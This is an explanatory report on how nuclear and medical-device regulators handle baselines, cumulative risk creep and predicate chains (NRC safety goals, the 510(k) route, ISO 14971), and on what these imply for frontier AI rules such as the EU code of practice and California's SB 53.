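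Engineers cannot observe a neighbour's yearly chance of death, so the NRC sets benchmarks for two events at the plant. One is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel loses cooling and overheats. The other is a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to take shelter or leave. The benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. If 3% of the people within a mile would die soon after such a release, the second benchmark would give each person in that area a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the objective.

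The benchmarks apply to each reactor, so they do not limit the total national risk. If 100 reactors were exactly at the core damage benchmark, the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the country would be about 1% a year. With 400 such reactors, it would be about 4%.

The commissioners decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Plants must meet detailed engineering rules regardless of their estimated risk, and the NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether those rules are strict enough.

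### Estimating the risk of a reactor

Before 1975, nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. Engineers assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and designed plants to withstand them, with generous margins. That year, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and add up the probabilities of the bad outcomes.

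They do this with an event tree, which runs forward from a starting event. (Nuclear analysts also use fault trees, as aviation engineers do, to estimate the probabilities at each branch.)

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 20 chance each year of losing power from the grid. Its emergency generators then fail 1 time in 500. In 1 in 10 of those failures, engineers do not restore power in time and the core is damaged. The containment, the thick structure around the reactor, fails early in 1 in 10 such accidents.

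| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The generators work | 1/20 × 499/500 | About 5 in 100 |
| The generators fail, but power returns in time | 1/20 × 1/500 × 9/10 | 9 in 100,000 |
| The core is damaged, but the containment holds | 1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 × 9/10 | 9 in a million |
| The core is damaged and the containment fails early | 1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 in a million |

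The last two rows give a core damage risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the benchmark. A real assessment adds up the risks from many such trees, covering pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes as well as power cuts.

### Two tests for every change

Operators often want to change a plant after the NRC has licensed it, for instance by testing some valves less often. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out how the agency judges such requests when operators support them with risk estimates. Operators may propose another method. Under the guide's method, the agency compares the changed plant with the plant as it is now, which is a moving baseline, and the plant's total risk with a fixed benchmark.

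| Increase in core damage risk per reactor-year | Increase in large early release risk per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if total risk is below the benchmarks |
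| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A change has to pass on both measures. If a plant's total risk appears to be considerably above a benchmark, the operator should look for ways to reduce it, and may have to justify not doing so even when the proposed change would increase risk only very slightly.

The NRC intentionally blurs the boundaries because the estimates are too rough to decide cases close to a line. It examines a request more closely the nearer the request is to a boundary. Besides having acceptable risk estimates, the change must preserve safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The operator also has to monitor the results afterwards.

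The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators remove every measure that was not essential. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

Small increases can still add up. Suppose an operator makes twelve changes, each of which raises the core damage risk by 9 in 10 million a year. Each is below 1 in a million, so each counts as very small. Together they add:

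12 × 9/10,000,000 = 108/10,000,000, or about 1.1 in 100,000

The NRC would not normally consider a single change of that size. This is the same problem as risk creep in AI, and the NRC addresses it by tracking the total. Operators should consider each new request in light of earlier ones, and report the effect of any submitted changes not yet in the plant's risk model. They may also list past changes that reduced risk. If a request is close to a limit, the operator has to describe the cumulative effect of its previous changes and whether the plant's risk is rising or falling.

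An operator may also combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another. But it cannot use a lower risk from unlikely events, such as an earthquake, to offset a higher risk from fairly likely ones, such as a leaking tube. Otherwise an operator could justify an increase in risk that it can estimate well with a reduction that is mostly theoretical.

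The guide does not set a separate limit on the sum of all past changes. Once a change is in the risk model, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A plant that starts at 5 in 100,000 could make 55 changes that each added 9 in 10 million before it reached the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The fixed benchmark eventually stops the increases, but only if somebody calculates the total. The smallest changes do not require that calculation, so tracking matters most for them.

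### Britain's duty to keep reducing risk

Under the American guide, an operator that meets both limits may let risk rise a little. British law instead requires operators to keep reducing risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, the courts interpreted this phrase to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

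Britain's nuclear regulator uses two risk levels when it applies this duty. For a member of the public near a site, the upper level is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, and the lower level is 1 in a million. Above the upper level, the risk is normally unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower level, the regulator does not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty still applies. Between the two, the operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

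For example, suppose a new pump would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for 40 more years. The pump would prevent 100 × 1/100,000 × 40 = 0.04 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the pump if it cost £500,000. But if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the operator would have to buy the pump at any price up to £800,000.

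A company cannot treat the upper level as an allowance to use up, and when a safeguard becomes cheaper, the law may require it. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on judgment. The operator usually knows the costs better than the regulator, but cannot be sure in advance how much safety will be enough.

The United States came close to a similar system. In 1980, the NRC's expert safety committee proposed a cost test and, for several kinds of risk, an upper limit and a lower goal. Under the cost test, operators would have had to spend up to $1 million to prevent each delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent each early death. The 1986 policy left out the cost test, partly because members of the same committee had come to worry that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions.

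### The operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards across the industry. They had concluded that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them.

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the institute. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and spend days watching how people work. They grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's results at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that the plant endangers their businesses. The industry's mutual insurer also considers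 the grades when it sets premiums.

These pressures were not always enough. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote bluntly to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that its influence depended on having the NRC in the background. Companies listened to their peers partly because the regulator could take harsher action.

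Plants did become more reliable. In 1980, a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The institute probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

The industry had advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Most operators were local monopolies, so they lost little by teaching each other. Federal law also makes them share the cost of compensation after a major accident, whoever caused it. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so one developer's accident could send business to another.

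Confidential grades encourage frankness, but the public cannot check whether they are too generous. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the problem earlier.

### Fukushima and the limits of the estimates

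The event tree above multiplies the chance that the grid fails by the chance that the generators fail. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, one earthquake led to both failures. On 11 March 2011, it cut the plant off from the grid, and about 50 minutes later the tsunami it triggered, roughly 14 metres high, flooded the site. The flood disabled all but one of the 13 emergency generators and much of the equipment for distributing power, and three reactors melted down.

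If a flood like this disabled the grid connection and the generators at the plant in the event tree once in 1,000 years, and prevented anyone from restoring power in time, it would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of core damage. That is 100 times the figure from the event tree. Making the generators more reliable in ordinary conditions would barely change the total.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could exceed 15 metres, but the company did not act on the result before the disaster. The NRC's guide acknowledges that risk assessments cannot explicitly measure how an organisation's performance affects risk, so even a complete model of the equipment would have left out part of the danger.

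Experience gives a rough check on the estimates. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,800 reactor-years, about twice the rate that the American benchmark allows. But three accidents are weak evidence, because a true rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years would still have given an 18% chance of three or more. The Chernobyl reactor was also a very different type from those in the United States.

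Estimates for similar plants can also differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and the same owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, then revised this to twice as likely. A revision that large could hide the effect of dozens of small changes. Comparing one plant's risk before and after a change is therefore more reliable if the same analysts use the same model for both estimates.

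After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American operators to keep portable pumps and generators where one disaster was unlikely to destroy them all. The equipment is useful whatever causes the power to fail, so operators do not have to predict the cause.

### The cost of strict limits

Besides costing money, strict limits can cause deaths if they lead a country to choose a more dangerous source of power. When the NRC's safety committee drafted its 1980 proposal, it estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large plant. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. A rule that prevented one death at a nuclear plant but kept a coal plant open would therefore do more harm than good.

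President Trump made a similar complaint about delay in Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order contrasts the 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two new ones that have entered commercial operation since. Regulation only partly explains the difference. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many projects went far over budget.

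The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also limited reviews of new reactors to 18 months and required the agency to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety.

### American rules since 2025

In March 2026, the NRC adopted Part 53, a new, optional way to license advanced reactors. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment mostly complements the older rules but is central to the new ones, including for emergency planning and security. Relying more on risk assessment could spare companies from rules written for other designs. But it also makes errors in the estimates more serious, and new designs have the least operating experience to check those estimates against.

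Operators of existing plants also gained flexibility. In June, the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to its existing test for plant changes, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026).

The most disputed proposal, in July, concerned radiation. American rules, much like Britain's, set maximum doses and also require facilities to keep exposure below them "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC proposed to keep the main limits but replace the second requirement with measures that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports the industry's longstanding complaint that the requirement is costly, slow and full of uncertainties.

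The executive order had also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption behind the requirement, which is that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency kept this assumption because the evidence did not support a safe threshold. The agency therefore justifies the change on grounds of clarity and cost, not on a finding that doses below the limit are harmless.

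Critics fear that doses will gradually rise towards the limits. In KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, the industry's trade association replies that operators will keep reducing doses, and the NRC points out that working in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. That argument is reasonable for workers, whose exposure costs the company money, but weaker for the public outside the plant. The proposal does not appear to have become final by early November.

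Several other changes affect how well the NRC can check a company's case. In October, it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had authorised. The NRC says it will still review each design independently. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports that the agency is losing staff unusually fast. One of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November rule that set strict deadlines for hearings in which people challenge a licence.

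On 17 November, the NRC also narrowed the work of the expert committee that had drafted the first safety goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop regularly reviewing the agency's safety research. It will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

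## Medical devices: comparison with products already sold

The NRC compares a changed reactor with the plant as it was before and with a benchmark for total risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most of the medical devices it reviews only with an existing product. A company may sell a new device if it is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and nobody has to show how safe the older one is.

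### The 510(k) route

In 1976, Congress first required the FDA to review medical devices before sale. Thousands of products were already on the market, so Congress let companies sell new versions by comparing them with the old ones. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires companies to notify the FDA. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a new type of device automatically falls into the highest of three risk classes unless the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to an existing device or reclassifies it. A 510(k) review has up to five steps.

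1. The maker names a predicate, meaning a device legally on the US market that will serve as the comparison. It can be a product from before 1976 or one that the FDA itself cleared by comparison.
2. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use. If it does not, the comparison fails.
3. The FDA compares the technology, such as the materials, design and source of energy. If there are no significant differences, the devices are equivalent.
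4. If the technology differs, the FDA decides whether the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do, the comparison fails.
5. If they do not, the maker provides data, usually from laboratory tests, to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

Suppose a company makes a catheter from a new plastic. The FDA would want to know whether the plastic irritates tissue, but that question applied to the old catheter too, and laboratory tests can largely answer it. A catheter designed to dissolve inside the body would raise a new question about where the fragments go.

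Premarket approval, the route for most high-risk devices, requires the maker to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, normally with clinical data. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* describes this process as costly and slow, and reports that the FDA usually exceeds its official review period of 180 days. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist quoted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), points out that approval does not always require a randomised trial.

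Once the FDA has cleared a device, other makers can use it as their predicate, so the baseline moves with each generation. Although each device has to be at least as safe as the one before, laboratory tests cannot detect every small difference, so risk can gradually increase over the generations, as it can with AI models.

The FDA does limit the problem within a single product. A manufacturer may make minor changes without a new submission, but it is supposed to compare the changed product with the version the FDA last cleared, so that it assesses all the changes since then together. Once the FDA clears a modified version, that version becomes the new baseline.

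### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip implant

In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study. The ASR XL was an artificial hip with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In a January 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg used FDA records to trace the hip's predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with to gain clearance), and the predicates of those predicates, back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

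The ASR XL combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal-on-metal contact, and an unusually large ball. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some of the predicates with large balls were partial hip replacements, in which the metal moves against the patient's cartilage instead of a metal cup, so their record was little evidence of how a large metal ball would wear against a metal cup.

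The chain led back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the finding that surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008, because patients with them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. One metal-on-metal hip had good clinical evidence behind it, but it had a much smaller ball and a layer of plastic in the cup.

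The ASR XL was already in use abroad, and in September 2008 Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that it needed replacing unusually often. The British registry later found that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. According to Redberg, replacing such hips could disable patients for long periods, sometimes leave them permanently dependent on a walker or wheelchair, and occasionally kill them. The metal could also release chromium into the blood, with unknown effects.

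Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. The arithmetic supports their argument, since researchers would have needed only about 110 patients in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 13% from one of 3%. The main drawback would have been delay, because they would have had to follow the patients for five years.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes how, in May 2011, after the worldwide recall, the FDA ordered makers of these hips to study how the implants performed in patients. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. Congress had intended since 1976 that high-risk devices go through premarket approval, but had let some of them use the 510(k) route in the meantime.

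### Meshes and surgical robots

Surgeons use surgical meshes to support weakened tissue, for example when repairing a hernia. The FDA cleared 77 of them from 2013 to 2015, and Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of the 74 that had public information about their predicates. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations, although its immediate predicate was only about four and a half years old. For 52 of the 74, the chain led back to products sold before 1976. The other chains ended at a device with no public record of its predicates.

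Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Three other meshes in the network caused serious harm, and their makers recalled them because of flaws in their design or materials. By then they had been on sale for three to five years, and other makers had already used them as predicates. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) were descended from at least one of the three.

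A mesh whose clearance traces back to a faulty one may not share the flaw, because its maker may have changed the faulty feature. Zargar and Carr accept that it is hard to measure how far flaws are passed on. But a recall removes only the faulty product, and nobody automatically re-examines the devices that reached the market by comparison with it. The FDA did eventually re-examine one group, meshes for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. It moved them into the high-risk class in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the last of them off the market because their makers had not shown that they were safe and effective enough.

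Gradual change can also produce something quite new. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, studied the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in its network, in 15 of the FDA's product categories. One of its ancestors was in the category for operating tables and another was in the category for surgical sponges. Researchers call this drift "predicate creep". A change of category indicates that the technology or its use has changed, but not that the device has become more dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing usually handles small changes well.

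### When the comparison product has been recalled

A maker may usually cite a predicate even after it has been recalled. Most recalls are voluntary, and some only correct a fault in products that stay on sale. According to RAPS, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market.

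*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations (2023)* examined 156 devices that had been cleared through the 510(k) route and were subject to Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, for faults likely to cause grave harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

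Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices descended from matched predicates without one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.6 to 11.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The study does not show that the predicates caused the later recalls. Some types of device are more dangerous than others, and matching may not have removed all of that difference. A company with poor quality control may also base its new products on its own old ones. Even so, a recalled predicate is a useful warning sign. If 5 in 1,000 comparison devices had a serious recall, then 32 in 1,000 devices with a recalled predicate would have one. That would justify a closer examination, though the other 968 would have no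 serious recall.

Alexander Everhart and colleagues published a broader study the same month. MedTech Dive reported that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, while devices with older predicates were less likely to be. Devices with several predicates also had more recalls, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). This last finding fits the hip case, where the danger came from a combination that no predicate shared.

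Full approval would not have prevented every failure either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. The researchers found that most features of the devices and their trials did not predict later recalls, and concluded that regulators also need strong monitoring after a device goes on sale.

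### A verdict that the FDA did not accept

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to review the 510(k) route. The institute reported in July 2011 that, with some exceptions, the route was not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective. It thought the FDA could not fix this as long as the legal test was substantial equivalence, and recommended designing a new system that combined review before sale with monitoring afterwards.

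The institute found too little information to tell how much danger the devices already on sale posed, and it did not claim that they were unsafe.

Shuren replied that the FDA did not want to eliminate the 510(k) route but was open to proposals for improving it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, said that the report's conclusions did not deserve serious consideration, and objected to replacing the existing system with an untested one. The practical concern was reasonable, since the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way and could not demand a large trial for each. But it did not address the institute's point that a device can be equivalent to one that nobody has properly tested.

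### Reforms since 2011

A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to move a type of device into a different risk class. The agency has also tried to improve the comparison with products already sold, with mixed results.

In 2018 the FDA considered discouraging manufacturers from using predicates more than ten years old. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* describes fierce opposition from the industry, which argued that many old devices were reliable and well understood. The FDA then focused on the quality of predicates instead of their age. Everhart and colleagues found that older predicates were associated with fewer recalls, which gives the industry's argument some support. An age limit would also not have prevented a chain like that of the meshes, because their immediate predicates were mostly recent.

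The FDA had more success with performance criteria. An April 2018 draft, described in Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications*, proposed letting some makers meet set criteria instead of testing their device against a predicate. The agency adopted the idea in 2019 for certain well-understood devices, such as simple catheters and bone screws. A maker must still identify a predicate, but the required strength of a bone screw does not change from one generation of screws to the next. Such criteria are possible only when engineers know which measurements matter for safety.

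In September 2023, the FDA published three draft guidances on choosing predicates, when to provide clinical data, and evidence for implants. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* recommends, among other things, choosing a predicate without a design-related recall. The advice would not be binding even if finalized. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed all three documents as "under construction", separately from those the agency planned to publish that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

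### ISO 14971 and the maker's own limit

Device makers also have to manage risks that a comparison with a predicate would miss. Most follow ISO 14971, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization last revised in 2019. It sets out a process for managing risk and lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable.

The manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It must base them on the applicable regulations and international standards, and take account of the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. It then lists the ways the device could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last.

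In an invented example, a pump delivers too much of a drug in 1 of every 10,000 treatments, and 1 in 20 of those overdoses causes serious injury. The risk of serious injury is therefore 1 in 200,000 per treatment. A manufacturer with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could accept the pump as it is, but one with a limit of 1 in a million would have to reduce the risk, perhaps with an automatic shut-off that stops nine in ten overdoses and brings the risk down to 1 in 2 million.

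Its freedom has limits, however. In ISO 14971, "state of the art" means what experts currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced technology. If most pumps now have a shut-off, the second manufacturer would find its limit hard to defend. This baseline becomes stricter as good practice improves, whereas a 510(k) applicant may choose an old predicate. European law goes further and requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so they cannot stop just because they have met their own limit.

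If a risk remains above the limit and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it, the manufacturer may still accept it when the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

Frontier developers likewise set their own criteria, but weighing benefits against risks is harder to justify for the harms covered by their safety frameworks. A patient offered a hip replacement would bear most of the risk and get most of the benefit, and can refuse the operation. The victims of a biological attack might never have used the model that helped the attacker.

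### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Committees of industry experts, regulators and others write ISO's standards by consensus. ISO has no power over manufacturers, and governments decide what legal weight to give the standards.

In the United States, a 1997 law lets the FDA formally recognise a standard. A maker can then declare that its device conforms, and the FDA may accept the declaration in place of some of the detailed evidence the agency would otherwise require. The FDA can also recognise a standard in part, or withdraw recognition later. In the European Union, a device that meets a standard listed in the *Official Journal* is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers. The FDA recognises ISO 14971, and the EU has listed its European version. In both systems a maker may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually easier.

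Regulators can also make a standard compulsory. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality management rules for device makers have incorporated another standard, ISO 13485, which requires risk management throughout the making of a device.

Recognizing a standard does not make it more specific. A standard for electrical equipment can limit the current that leaks into a patient, and a laboratory can test whether a device stays within that limit. A company that conforms to ISO 14971 has followed a sound process, but it sets its own limit for acceptable risk, which may be looser than a competitor's. An AI standard that only required developers to define and document their thresholds would have the same weakness.

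### When a comparison can replace a full assessment

Comparison with an existing device works well when the change is small and that device has a long, good record. Repeating a large trial for a catheter with a slightly different handle would take money and patients' time to learn very little. An AI developer could reasonably make a similar argument for a minor update to a model it has tested thoroughly, as long as it had checked that the update did not add dangerous abilities or weaken the safeguards.

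The argument fails if nobody has shown that the older model is safe enough. It also fails if a developer compares each feature of a new model with a different predecessor. For example, a developer might compare the new model's biology knowledge with one older model and its ability to carry out long tasks with another. If neither older model had both abilities, these comparisons would not show what a model with both could do, just as DePuy's predicates did not show how the combination of features in its device would behave.

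Like the GAMAB principle in European transport, the 510(k) test is meant to allow no added risk. Both would limit total risk less well in AI, because new models usually join older ones instead of replacing them.

Medicine also has a way to detect mistaken comparisons. Registries in Australia and Britain counted how many patients needed a second operation, and within a few years the ASR XL had an unusually high rate. For the rare, extreme harms that AI safety frameworks cover, a developer cannot wait for enough failures to show that a comparison was wrong.

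## The shared standards being written for AI

By December 2026, frontier developers had legal duties in the European Union and California, and six of them had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Three of the six were also planning their own standards body. Together, these arrangements cover which harms a developer must consider, what it must write down, and who should check its work. But like ISO 14971, they let each developer set its own limit on acceptable risk.

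### Europe's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act is brief about what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must do, so independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

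Signatories have to assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the developer's model has reached, so that the next level of danger is described in advance. The developer then sets criteria, including a safety margin, for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards.

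The code specifies how a developer should make the decision but sets no maximum likelihood of harm. The Commission's AI Office receives each signatory's framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines. The office can therefore challenge a developer's reasoning but has no common figure to compare the result with.

A model can also reach a developer's highest tier, leaving none above it. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. To have a tier above Astra, OpenAI would have to write a new one, and it would decide how much higher to set it.

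### When a model counts as similarly safe

The code lets a developer skip independent testing of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Normally, the reference model must have gone through the full process, in which its developer judged its risks acceptable and reported them to the AI Office. The new model must not create materially different dangers, and its scores on quick benchmark tests must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's.

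This is stricter than the FDA's 510(k) route in one respect, because a medical device can serve as a predicate even if nobody has shown it is safe. But the code also accepts models that were on the market before July 2025, unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable. Congress made a similar allowance in 1976 for devices already on sale.

The developer must also know a good deal about the reference model, including its design and safeguards. It will know this about its own models but rarely about a rival's closed model, so it could not easily excuse itself under the provision by pointing to a competitor.

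Small increases could still add up. If the permitted margin is half a point on a benchmark, and each model accepted this way becomes the reference for the next, the score could rise five points over ten releases without any outside testing. A developer could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

The code's security baseline moves with open-weight models. A developer is exempt from the commitment to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. The reasoning is much the same as that behind Google DeepMind's clause on model weights, and it fails if the open-weight model is better in general but worse at the particular task an attacker cares about. If closed models stay less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a developer could become exempt within a year of releasing a model, without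 changing it.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

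The law therefore specifies S, the size of harm in a risk threshold, but not p, the highest acceptable probability of that harm. Two developers could agree that a model might help someone kill 51 people and still disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is acceptable. California's S is far lower than the pandemic-scale damage in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

The statute also sets a baseline. As enacted in 2025, it does not count risks from information a model provides if the public can get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). This is a pre-AI baseline, in Alaga and Chen's terms. Suppose a model gives a user ten pieces of information for making a weapon. Seven are in textbooks, two are available only from a rival's chatbot, and one is new. The developer may disregard the seven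 in textbooks but has to count the other three.

However, the baseline rises as more information becomes public. If someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a website, the website might count as a source other than a model, and later developers could then disregard that answer. So a rival's model cannot raise the baseline directly, but its users might raise it by publishing the model's answers.

The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself. It would be hard to apply to a model that studies a photograph of a failed experiment and works out what went wrong, because no public source would contain the same advice.

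SB 53 leaves most of the remaining decisions to the developer. Besides thresholds, a large developer's published framework must cover its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include failing to follow the company's own framework. This gives the framework some legal force, but developers that make specific commitments are more exposed to penalties, because vague commitments are hard to break.

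### How OpenAI applies both sets of rules

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model could "materially contribute to greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" of losses in one incident. This wording omits serious injuries, which California includes, but OpenAI gives it as an example of severe harm, not a complete definition.

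The framework's tiers compare models with several different things.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Removes obstacles that stop small organisations from expanding their attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack |
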